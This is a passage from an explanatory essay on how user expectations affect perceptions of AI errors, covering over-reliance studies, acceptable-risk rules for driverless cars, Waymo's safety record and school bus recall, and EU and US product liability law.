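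Preparing people for the errors did not clearly help overall. Average acceptance was 5.40 for those who saw one of the three designs and 5.25 for those who saw none, but chance could explain the difference. When the researchers analysed the two versions separately, the designs raised satisfaction and acceptance only for the version that missed more requests. They also left out people who saw a combination of designs, because those people started with different attitudes. The benefit is plausible, since that version's errors were the ones people minded, but the result needs replication.

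Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, found a much larger effect from a single phrase describing a bot. People planned a trip from Montreal by text chat with what they thought was a bot, but hired customer-support workers wrote the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the bot. Some people read that the bot was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", others on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". A control group read no description. The analysis covered 140 people, who rated the bot from 1 to 5.

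| Description | Usability expected | Usability after the chat | Intention to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less competent | 2.41 | 4.02 | 4.25 |
| More competent | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.42 |

The conversations did not differ noticeably in vocabulary, so the description probably produced most of the difference in ratings. Khadpe and colleagues explain the result with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it departs from what they expected. They interpret the lower ratings for the "professional" bot as a sign that users did not tolerate gaps in its knowledge. But the bot's usability exceeded expectations in both groups, by about 1.6 points for the modest descriptions and 0.5 for the impressive ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people raise their ratings when a bot exceeds their expectations than that they lower them when it falls short.

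A follow-up with 120 people tested five descriptions of increasing competence. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the "toddler", 3.55 for a "young student" and 3.35 for a "trained professional". Nearly all the benefit came from the lowest description, which few companies would use for a travel service.

High expectations can also improve ratings. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated an interactive system more highly after reading a positive review of it, and less highly after a negative one. This is assimilation, the tendency to see what one expects, and Oliver's model of satisfaction includes the same upward effect. Khadpe and colleagues also found that people were more willing to cooperate with a bot when its description made it sound friendly. Contrast seems more likely when users can easily tell how well a system did, and assimilation when they cannot, though none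 of these experiments tested that explanation.

These experiments measured confidence, willingness to bet, satisfaction and intention to use, but none asked people whether the system had failed. Presumably, a person who is less satisfied with the same output will be quicker to call it a failure, but satisfaction and acceptance do not always go together.

### How high expectations reduce checking

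An error can disappoint users only if they notice it. In a 1993 experiment that researchers still cite as the classic demonstration of complacency, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people operate a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants were supposed to catch. They caught far fewer of these when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between higher and lower. They did well when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

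Users have little reason to keep checking an AI system that performs steadily, and busy users will look where problems seem more likely. This can be a sensible use of limited attention, so complacency is hard to cure by telling people to be careful. The experiment varied how steadily the automation performed and how busy people were, not what they expected of it, so it supports the link between expectations and checking only indirectly. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) describes other habits behind over-reliance. These include automation bias, which is a preference for a machine's recommendation over information from other sources, and confirmation bias, which is a preference for whatever matches the user's existing beliefs.

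In a 2025 survey, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of using generative AI at work. People reported thinking less critically about a task when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do it, and more critically when they were more confident in their own. This is consistent with high expectations reducing checking, but people may also become confident in AI on tasks that need little thought, and they may misremember how much they checked. A better study would follow the same users for months, plant known errors in the AI's answers, and record how often they open a source or run a test before accepting an answer.

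Checking less can also keep people from noticing that they trust an assistant too much. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of an assistant's answers contain an error that a check would reveal. Someone who checks every answer will find an error about once in 50 answers. Someone who checks one in ten will find one about once in 500, and may reasonably conclude that the assistant has improved. That person will then check even less, and is more likely to discover the next error from its consequences. They will be very disappointed because they trusted the assistant, and the harm may be large because nobody caught the error. How quickly the harm grows depends on how much the error rate falls compared with the rate of checking, which matters when a developer has to argue that a system is safe.

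The two effects call for different responses. A company can reduce complaints by lowering expectations or hiding errors. Dietvorst and colleagues observe that people are much more willing to use algorithms when they do not see them make mistakes, as when a patient never sees the software a doctor consults. But hiding errors also removes the evidence users need to decide when to check. To reduce harm, the company needs users to know which outputs are likely to be wrong, even if that makes the product look worse.

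### Setting expectations and prompting checks

**Accuracy statements** are easy to provide, and Kocielnik's gauge brought users' expectations closer to the truth. It also reduced their feeling of control over the assistant, from 5.49 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale. A single percentage improves calibration on average but doesn't show users which outputs to check. A nurse who knows that 98% of transcripts are correct still has to decide whether to listen to a particular message. Figures for each kind of message would be more useful, but they would need updating whenever the vendor changed the software.

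Explaining why a system errs gives users more information, but it can also lead them to trust the system too much. In the studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve the trust. The explanation reduced disuse but led to some misuse. An explanation should help most when it identifies the cases to check, such as messages left on a bad line. If it only makes errors seem understandable, people may stop worrying about them.

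**Uncertainty displays** mark individual outputs as doubtful. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and were right more often. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. The warnings reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

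Such warnings are useful only if they are selective. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and note that designers often forget how rare the real problem is when they decide how sensitive to make an alarm. Suppose ten of every 1,000 transcripts contain a dangerous error, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the other 990. That makes about 59 warnings, of which only 15% are justified. The nurse might soon ignore them all. If the vendor made the warnings rarer, each would be more credible, but the software would miss more of the dangerous errors. As transcription improves and errors become rarer, a larger share of the warnings will be false alarms.

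**Modest descriptions** improved ratings in Khadpe's experiment but made people less interested in trying the bot. Among 80 people who only read a description, average interest was 2.95 out of 5 when the description made the bot sound competent and 1.50 when it did not. A company that describes its product modestly therefore risks losing customers to one that does not. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a competent image and lowering expectations once they start, for instance by having the bot say it is still learning. They did not test this, and some users might feel misled. The litigation over Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, also raises the question of whether marketing led people to expect too much.

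The modest descriptions in that experiment were also false, because skilled people wrote the replies. Labeling a competent assistant a "toddler" produces good ratings by first making users distrust it, and users who believe the label might check work that does not need checking. Kocielnik and colleagues avoided deception partly for ethical reasons and partly because they expected long-term users to discover a system's true performance.

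Giving users some control is another way to keep them from abandoning an imperfect system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found in three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Having this control would not necessarily make people check the output more, and a user who has adjusted an answer might feel more confident in it without verifying it.

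Forced checking addresses over-reliance most directly. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions of it with 199 people, who chose ingredient substitutions to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it. They followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw each suggestion immediately with an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that judges designs by user satisfaction would probably reject the ones that prevent the most errors.

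Most of these remedies have been tested only in short sessions. People spent an average of about ten minutes on Kocielnik's second study and about 15 on Khadpe's first. Khadpe and colleagues cite research in which expectations formed before use still influenced evaluations after weeks with a service. But users may click past a warning by the hundredth day even if it worked on the first, and people who must answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may learn to enter anything.

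Limiting forced checks to the riskiest outputs should slow that process and save time. The doctor's office could require the nurse to play the recording whenever a transcript mentions a drug or an allergy. The nurse would then listen to the penicillin message no matter how accurate the other transcripts had been. The rule would miss a message in which the software had replaced the drug's name with an ordinary word, so the office would also need to play a few recordings at random.

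## Driverless cars and the question of how safe is safe enough

A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot check a turn before the car makes it, unlike a nurse, who can play the recording of a doubtful voicemail. A pedestrian in the car's path never agreed to rely on it at all. Someone else therefore has to decide in advance how safe the car must be. Engineers and regulators usually do this by comparing it with a benchmark, such as an average human driver, an earlier system or an ideal driver who always pays attention. Only some of these benchmarks change as technology improves.

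### Four rules for acceptable risk

A driverless car has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm than human drivers would. People usually measure this harm in deaths. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues for also counting injuries, using figures from similar roads, and considering whether the car puts pedestrians and cyclists at more risk. The balance also depends on which human-driven vehicle is used for comparison. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) specifies a "state of the art human-driven vehicle", which rules out comparing a new driverless car with a 20-year-old car with a human driver and no automatic emergency braking.

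GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good") is a French railway rule that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one. Because the rule applies to overall safety, the new system can be worse in one respect if it compensates in another.

A third rule requires companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), without comparing it to a benchmark. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an English court held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A car company that follows this rule has to keep adding precautions until the next one fails that test, even if its cars are already much safer than human drivers.

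Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a fourth standard, the "careful and competent" human driver. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that British law already judges human drivers by this standard. It describes how people should drive, and many don't meet it.

### How each limit moves

In this invented example, regulators accept a driverless system with 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, the same rate as human drivers. Its successor has a rate of only 0.2, and another company then proposes a system with a rate of 0.7. To estimate the rate for careful drivers, suppose that impaired or distracted people do a tenth of all human driving and cause half of the deaths. The other drivers then have 0.5 deaths per 90 million miles, or about 0.56 per 100 million.

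| Rule | Limit for the second system | Limit for the third system | Does 0.7 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance, fixed human average | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Careful and competent driver | 0.56 | 0.56 | No |
| GAMAB | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| ALARP | No set number | No set number | Depends on the cost of further safety |

Only GAMAB makes each improvement the new minimum. This makes sense if the third system would replace the second, because the change would lead to 0.5 more deaths per 100 million miles. But if the third system would serve towns that have only human drivers, rejecting it would lead to 0.3 more deaths over the same distance. The right comparison therefore depends on what the new car would replace.

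GAMAB can also base a requirement on a lucky record. A system with a true rate of 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles would cause one death on average over 500 million miles, but it has a 37% chance of causing none. A regulator who treated a record of no deaths as the true rate would set the next limit at zero.

The ALARP limit depends on the price of safety measures. Suppose the third system runs in 10,000 cars that drive 500 million miles a year, and an extra sensor would cut its rate from 0.7 to 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, preventing 1.5 deaths a year. If the sensor costs $200 per car per year, each death prevented costs about $1.3 million, and the company should clearly install it. At $20,000 per car, each costs about $133 million, and the company could probably refuse. As sensors get cheaper, a car without one can become unacceptable even if nobody expects more of it than before.

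Even a standard based on the average human driver can change over time unless regulators fix the figure. In the United States, the average has barely changed since 2014, staying at about 1.1–1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Britain, however, aims to cut road deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035. If the human rate in the example fell that much, from 1.0 to 0.35, a system with a rate of 0.7 would pass today but fail in 2035.

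### The careful driver and the attentive driver

The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advised on the British law, considered three standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, and safer than the average driver. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. Parliament set the safety of careful and competent drivers as the minimum and also required that automated vehicles make the roads safer overall.

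*Automated vehicles* (2026), published by the Department for Transport in June 2026, sets out ten draft principles for applying the "careful and competent" standard. They mostly describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because Britain will not have enough driverless cars for reliable statistics for some time. It also rejected a higher standard than careful and competent, because nobody had defined one and it would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and probably delay the cars.

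Some respondents thought the standard was not ambitious enough for machines that never get tired or drunk. The department also cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities suggesting that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. So a higher standard that delays approval might speed up adoption afterwards. The consultation closed in September, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go to Parliament next year.

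The robotaxi company Waymo uses a similar comparator in some of its tests of how well its software avoids collisions. The comparator is a driver it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", who is sober and already looking at the danger when it develops. NIEON is a stricter standard than an average driver because real people are often looking elsewhere. But it is narrower than the British standard, since a careful driver would slow down near a school before any conflict developed.

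Waymo cannot easily turn NIEON into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Its published crash statistics therefore compare its cars with ordinary drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A car could crash less often than that average and still crash more often than a careful driver.

### What the crash records show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58) than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the government and published its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

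The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would typically report to the police. The researchers had to judge which crashes belonged in that second group, because companies report scrapes that most people would not. They counted only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged as serious enough to include. They could not calculate rates for companies other than Waymo, which do not publish their mileage.

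How safe a driverless car seems depends heavily on which city's drivers it is compared with. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles where it operates in San Francisco, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. A driverless car with 2.0 injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 70% lower than human drivers in San Francisco and slightly higher than those in Phoenix.

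Waymo's safety advantage is only slightly smaller when its cars are compared with newer human-driven cars. In a study of insurance claims, conducted by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models. By these figures, recent models had about 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall.

It is still uncertain whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three or four deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, which Waymo agrees is too few for a reliable comparison. Its cars have also driven mainly in cities with little snow, and the figures exclude motorways.

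### What the public says it wants

People asked directly how much safer a driverless car should be may just guess. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) used an indirect method, surveying 239 people in China about human-driven cars and 260 about self-driving ones. Each person rated how acceptable various levels of risk were, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers used these ratings to estimate the risk that a given share of each group would accept. Half would accept about 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human-driven cars, but only 0.5 from self-driving ones. Across a range of shares, people implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe.

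Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and found ratios of 5.5 for deaths and 4.0 for injuries, compared with 4.7 and 2.4 in China. In a further study, 292 Chinese students considered riding either with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, both as safe as the average driver. They accepted the self-driving car's risk less readily because they trusted the car less, rather than because they found it more frightening.

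The death rates respondents said they would accept are a poor guide to what people will tolerate. China's actual rate was about 188 road deaths per million people a year, roughly 90 times what half the respondents would accept from human drivers, yet people there still use cars. The ratio between the accepted rates for self-driving and human-driven cars is more informative, since both groups of respondents presumably understated what they would tolerate.

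In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people in the United States demand a high level of safety from self-driving cars. About half of the 1,745 people in their first analysis gave the minimum safety they would require of a self-driving taxi, and the other half gave it for a human taxi driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them, and those who rated themselves as safer drivers demanded more of the car.

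People's belief that they drive more safely than most may not be why they demand so much safety from self-driving cars. In an online experiment with 1,925 people, the average respondent wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Telling people that most drivers overrate themselves lowered their self-ratings by 12 percentile points. It also lowered the safety they demanded of a human driver, but had no clear effect on what they demanded of the car.

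Waymo's cars now seem to exceed the ratios in the Chinese and Korean surveys when measured by injuries, since 82% fewer injury crashes makes them about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers. Nobody can say yet whether the same is true for deaths. None of these surveys shows whether demands are rising, because respondents answered only once, about cars that most had never ridden in. Shariff and colleagues do cite polls by the American Automobile Association in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. They link the rise partly to fatal crashes involving Uber's and Tesla's technology, so a few prominent crashes may affect opinion more than gradual improvement does.

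### Harm without a malfunction

A car can crash even if every part works as specified, as the Mars Polar Lander did. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It requires developers to remove unreasonable risk from two kinds of functional insufficiency. The first is an insufficient specification, which is much like what Avižienis and colleagues call a specification fault. The second is a performance limitation, which means that the car cannot do what it should in some conditions, such as when low sun blinds a camera.

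The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver stops watching the road because an assistance system usually steers well. As assistance improves and drivers become more complacent, misuse that once seemed unlikely becomes foreseeable, and developers have to design for it.

Developers of driverless cars sort driving situations into known and unknown, and hazardous and harmless. They try to make the known hazardous situations safe and to discover the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests, but they cannot prove that they have found them all. The remaining risk is also hard to estimate because, as *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out, data on how often human drivers meet a situation may not apply to automated cars, which drive differently.

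### Driverless cars and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in its filing for *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The software had a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses. After an August release changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, it began to classify cars as being in the school bus's way and needing to move.

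The sensors worked, but the cars acted on an intended feature when they should have prioritised staying still. This resembles an insufficient specification. It was also a regression, because the behaviour first appeared with the August release. Waymo installed a fix in November. In December its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and still decided to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles.

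The recalled behaviour caused no collisions, so it did not affect the crash statistics. Waymo could have had a positive risk balance when its cars passed the buses, even though a careful and competent driver would have waited. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN and EU rules use human driving as the baseline but leave unclear how developers should address anything beyond net accident statistics.

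The two standards can lead to very different judgments of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the fix. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four human drivers went past. The car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals, the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Another driver followed. The car did fairly well compared with the people around it, but it still broke Texas law.

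Austin's school district documented 19 school bus violations and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the software fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

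Some safety officials think the public is too strict about driverless cars. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, said in response to the July study that people had expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA, *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). A Streetsblog USA (2026) headline about the same study called the human standard "way too low".

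The school bus case is weak evidence that expectations have risen, because the law already required every driver to stop. There is also good reason to treat a software fault more seriously than one person's mistake, because a single release can put the same fault into thousands of cars, while the company can correct them all at once. Nobody has published how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass school buses per encounter, so it is not clear which break this law more often.

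### Whether waiting costs lives

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how many lives different approval policies for driverless cars would save. According to Shariff and colleagues' summary of the result, allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The cars would start preventing deaths sooner, and developers could use the experience gained on the road to improve them faster.

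The argument depends on how long crashes by early driverless cars would delay safer ones, as a simplified example shows. Suppose driverless cars could take over 300 billion miles of driving a year on which people would cause 3,000 deaths. Cars that are 10% safer than people would save 300 lives a year. Cars that are 80% safer would save 2,400 a year, but will not exist for five years. Using the first cars until then would save 1,500 lives. But if their crashes cause a backlash that delays the better cars by more than about seven and a half months, the delay would cause more deaths than the early start prevented.

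Liu and colleagues warn of such a backlash, and Shariff and colleagues agree that early crashes could create lasting reluctance. They cite research on "betrayal aversion", in which people object especially strongly to harm from something meant to protect them. Participants in that research preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working but a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Approving driverless cars also saves nobody if people refuse to ride in them, and most respondents said they would refuse if the cars were only 10% safer.

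The case against waiting becomes stronger once cars are much safer than human drivers. In the example, improving them from 80% to 90% safer would save another 300 lives a year. If a regulator kept the 80% safer cars off the road for one year to get that improvement, 2,400 lives would be lost, and the improvement would take eight years to save as many. If developers could have made the same improvement with the cars in service, the delay would never make up for those deaths.

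This calculation counts all lives equally, so it ignores who bears the risk. Suppose deaths on a city's roads fall from 100 to 80, but pedestrian deaths rise from 30 to 40. The risk balance is positive, and GAMAB would probably allow the change because it applies to overall safety. Pedestrians could reasonably object that they face more danger so that passengers can be safer. Britain's draft principles would rule out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group. Waymo's record so far does not show such a shift, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

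New kinds of crash are harder to weigh against the old ones. Supporters often claimed that driverless cars would prevent over 90% of deaths because human error contributes to that share of crashes. Shariff and colleagues object that this assumes the cars will introduce no new dangers. Waymo recalled its software again in 2026 because its cars could slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads. People make that mistake too, but a fleet with the same software flaw could make it in many places during one storm, and years of good statistics from dry roads would not reveal the risk.

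The statistics also describe past software. Waymo combines all its releases because splitting them would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, so a fault in the latest release barely changes the total. Deaths are rarer than other crash outcomes, so measuring them takes even more miles. If human drivers have 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous driverless car has a 5% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death. A regulator could approve a small fleet and let it grow as evidence accumulates, which would limit both the harm from a bad system and the delay to a good one. But each major software update would make some of the earlier miles less relevant, and the regulator would have to decide how many still count.

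## Product liability law and the safety a person is entitled to expect

A regulator decides how safe a driverless car must be before approving it, but if the car later injures someone, a court may have to decide whether it was safe enough. Product liability law makes companies pay for harm from defective products, and courts in Europe and the United States often define a defect by the safety that people expect. Rising expectations could therefore make a product defective even if the product hasn't changed. Courts limit this effect by considering what people in general are entitled to expect, and usually by applying the standards in place when the product left its maker's control. An AI product that its maker keeps updating may never leave the maker's control.

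### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has decided a case under it yet. It covers software, including software that runs on the company's own servers, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or the loss of certain property or data. Purely financial loss does not count, so the directive does not cover a chatbot whose bad investment advice costs someone their savings.

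Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The legal requirements work like a specification. If a safety rule requires a machine to log what it does and it keeps no log, the court presumes the machine is defective, though the manufacturer can rebut that presumption.

The safety a person is entitled to expect is a normative expectation. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), courts should assess objectively what the public at large may expect, rather than what any particular person may. The injured person's own belief therefore does not decide the case. A gardener who knew that a robot mower sometimes failed to detect feet may still be entitled to one that detects them, while believing that a mower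 could never fail does not entitle anyone to a perfect one. The public may expect especially high safety from products that can do great harm, such as life-sustaining medical devices.

### What can raise the European standard

Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product. A company that advertises dictation software as fit for writing prescriptions gives the public reason to expect more of it. Warnings do not lower the standard as easily, because a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

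Courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The recitals give the example of someone who loses concentration while using machinery. Users' reliance on a product therefore becomes part of the legal standard, much as SOTIF makes it part of car design. Experiments on complacency could then become evidence in court.

A product's ability to learn after its sale also affects the safety a person is entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

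For AI, the most important circumstance may be the date. Courts normally consider when the product went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it after that, when that control ended. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, even if it never does. The maker of an ordinary kettle sold in 2027 would be held to the expectations of 2027. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it, so if the chatbot injures someone in 2031, the court would presumably apply the expectations of 2031. The legislators did not spell this out, but if courts read Article 7 that way, even a model that never changes, like those on Chatbot Arena, could be held to a rising legal standard.

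A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Under Article 11(2), it loses that defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Suppose a household robot seems secure when it is sold in 2027, but in 2029 researchers discover a way for hackers to take over its arms. If the manufacturer could send out a fix but does not, and a hacker injures the owner, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the robot was secure when it was sold.

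This gives companies a strong reason to supply safety updates, but the directive's recitals state that it imposes no obligation to provide them. If the manufacturer offers an update and the owner carelessly fails to install it, a court can reduce or refuse the owner's compensation.

If an update substantially modifies a product, the law also treats the product as entering the market on the day of the change. An update can do this, for instance, by changing the product's purpose in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee and creating a new hazard. A chatbot launched in 2025 would probably come under the new directive if its developer substantially modified it in 2027.

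### What holds the standard still

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one exists, whether the better one came before or after it. The same applies to updates, so releasing a safer version is not an admission that the old one was defective. The recitals give consumer choice and the need to encourage innovation as reasons for the rule. Without it, each improvement by one company could make all its competitors' products defective, much as GAMAB makes each safer railway system the minimum for the next.

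The word "sole" leaves room for argument. If one manufacturer sells a robot mower that recognises hedgehogs, other mowers are not defective for running them over. But if nearly every mower has recognised children for ten years, an injured child's parents can argue that the public has become entitled to expect this. The better mowers would then be evidence of the standard, not the only reason for finding a defect. The directive contains no rule for how common a safety feature must be before this argument succeeds.

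Manufacturers also have a defence if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. A company's own ignorance is not a defence. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product.

The defence weakens over time if the manufacturer keeps control of the product. A company that gave up control in 2027 might be able to use it for a hazard that nobody could have discovered that year. If researchers publish the hazard in 2029, a company that can still update its product in 2030 will find the defence hard to use. The defence is also unlikely to help with well-known errors, such as a chatbot's invented references.

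The ten-year period after which most claims expire is a firmer limit. Legislators set a limit partly because products age and safety standards rise. But a substantial modification starts a new period, so a company that keeps substantially modifying its product may never benefit from the limit.

### From users' expectations to users' needs

The European Commission's 2022 proposal listed, among the circumstances for courts to consider, the "specific expectations" of the end-users for whom the product was intended. The final text refers instead to the "specific needs" of the group of users. The recitals do not explain the change. It may have been meant to protect the objective test, since a court that gave weight to one group's expectations could hold a company to whatever its most enthusiastic customers believed about the product.

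The difference could matter for a health chatbot popular with older people. Under the proposal, an injured user might have argued that older users generally expected the chatbot to be as reliable as a doctor. Under the final text, the user would have a better argument if many older users had poor eyesight and the chatbot displayed dosages in tiny print. Needs are a steadier standard than expectations, since improvements in chatbots don't make poor eyesight more common. Users' beliefs can still matter indirectly, through how the company presented the chatbot and how it could foresee people using it.

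### Two American tests

American product liability law varies by state. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe.

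The two tests can give different results. If everyone knows that a driver-assistance system cannot detect parked cars, but a $20 part would fix this, the system may pass the consumer-expectations test and fail the risk-utility test. If a company convinces the public that its system can detect cars through thick fog, which no available technology can do, the system may fail the consumer-expectations test and pass the risk-utility test. Marketing therefore matters more under the consumer-expectations test, while cheaper and better engineering matters more under the risk-utility test.

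Courts have been reluctant to apply the consumer-expectations test to unfamiliar technology. In California, the judge must first decide whether the test can apply to the product (Justia, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, notes). In March 2026 the California Court of Appeal (2026) ruled against Mallory Harcourt, whose two-year-old son had climbed into her Tesla, started it and driven it into her. Harcourt relied only on the consumer-expectations test. She had to show that the design fell below the minimum safety that ordinary consumers commonly assume, and her own surprise was not enough to show this (Axelrad, 2026, *Harcourt v. Tesla*).

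In *Jauregui v. Paccar Inc* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to a driver-assistance system. The plaintiff had not shown what consumers would expect of the system. The court contrasted this with an earlier case about seat belts, which people learn about as children and use every day. This reasoning implies that the consumer-expectations test is hardest for injured people to use when a technology is new. As people get used to AI systems, they may form the common expectations that the test requires, which would allow more injured people to use it.

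American law also limits the use of later improvements to show that an older product was defective. A Florida statute requires courts to judge a design by the state of the art when the company made the product, not when the injury occurred. According to Bowman and Brooke, a law firm that defends manufacturers, an Arizona appeals court allowed the plaintiffs in *Maywald v. Toyota*, a case about a car without certain driver-assistance technology, to prove a defect by weighing risks against benefits. The state's supreme court disagreed in July 2026. According to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Arizona Supreme Court Reaffirms Two-Part Framework for Strict Product Liability*, plaintiffs must first prove independently that the product was defective. Only then can the state's two tests, one of which weighs risks against benefits, help show whether the defect made the product unreasonably dangerous.

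### How the courts treated the name "Autopilot"

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it while pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour. The car went through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes.

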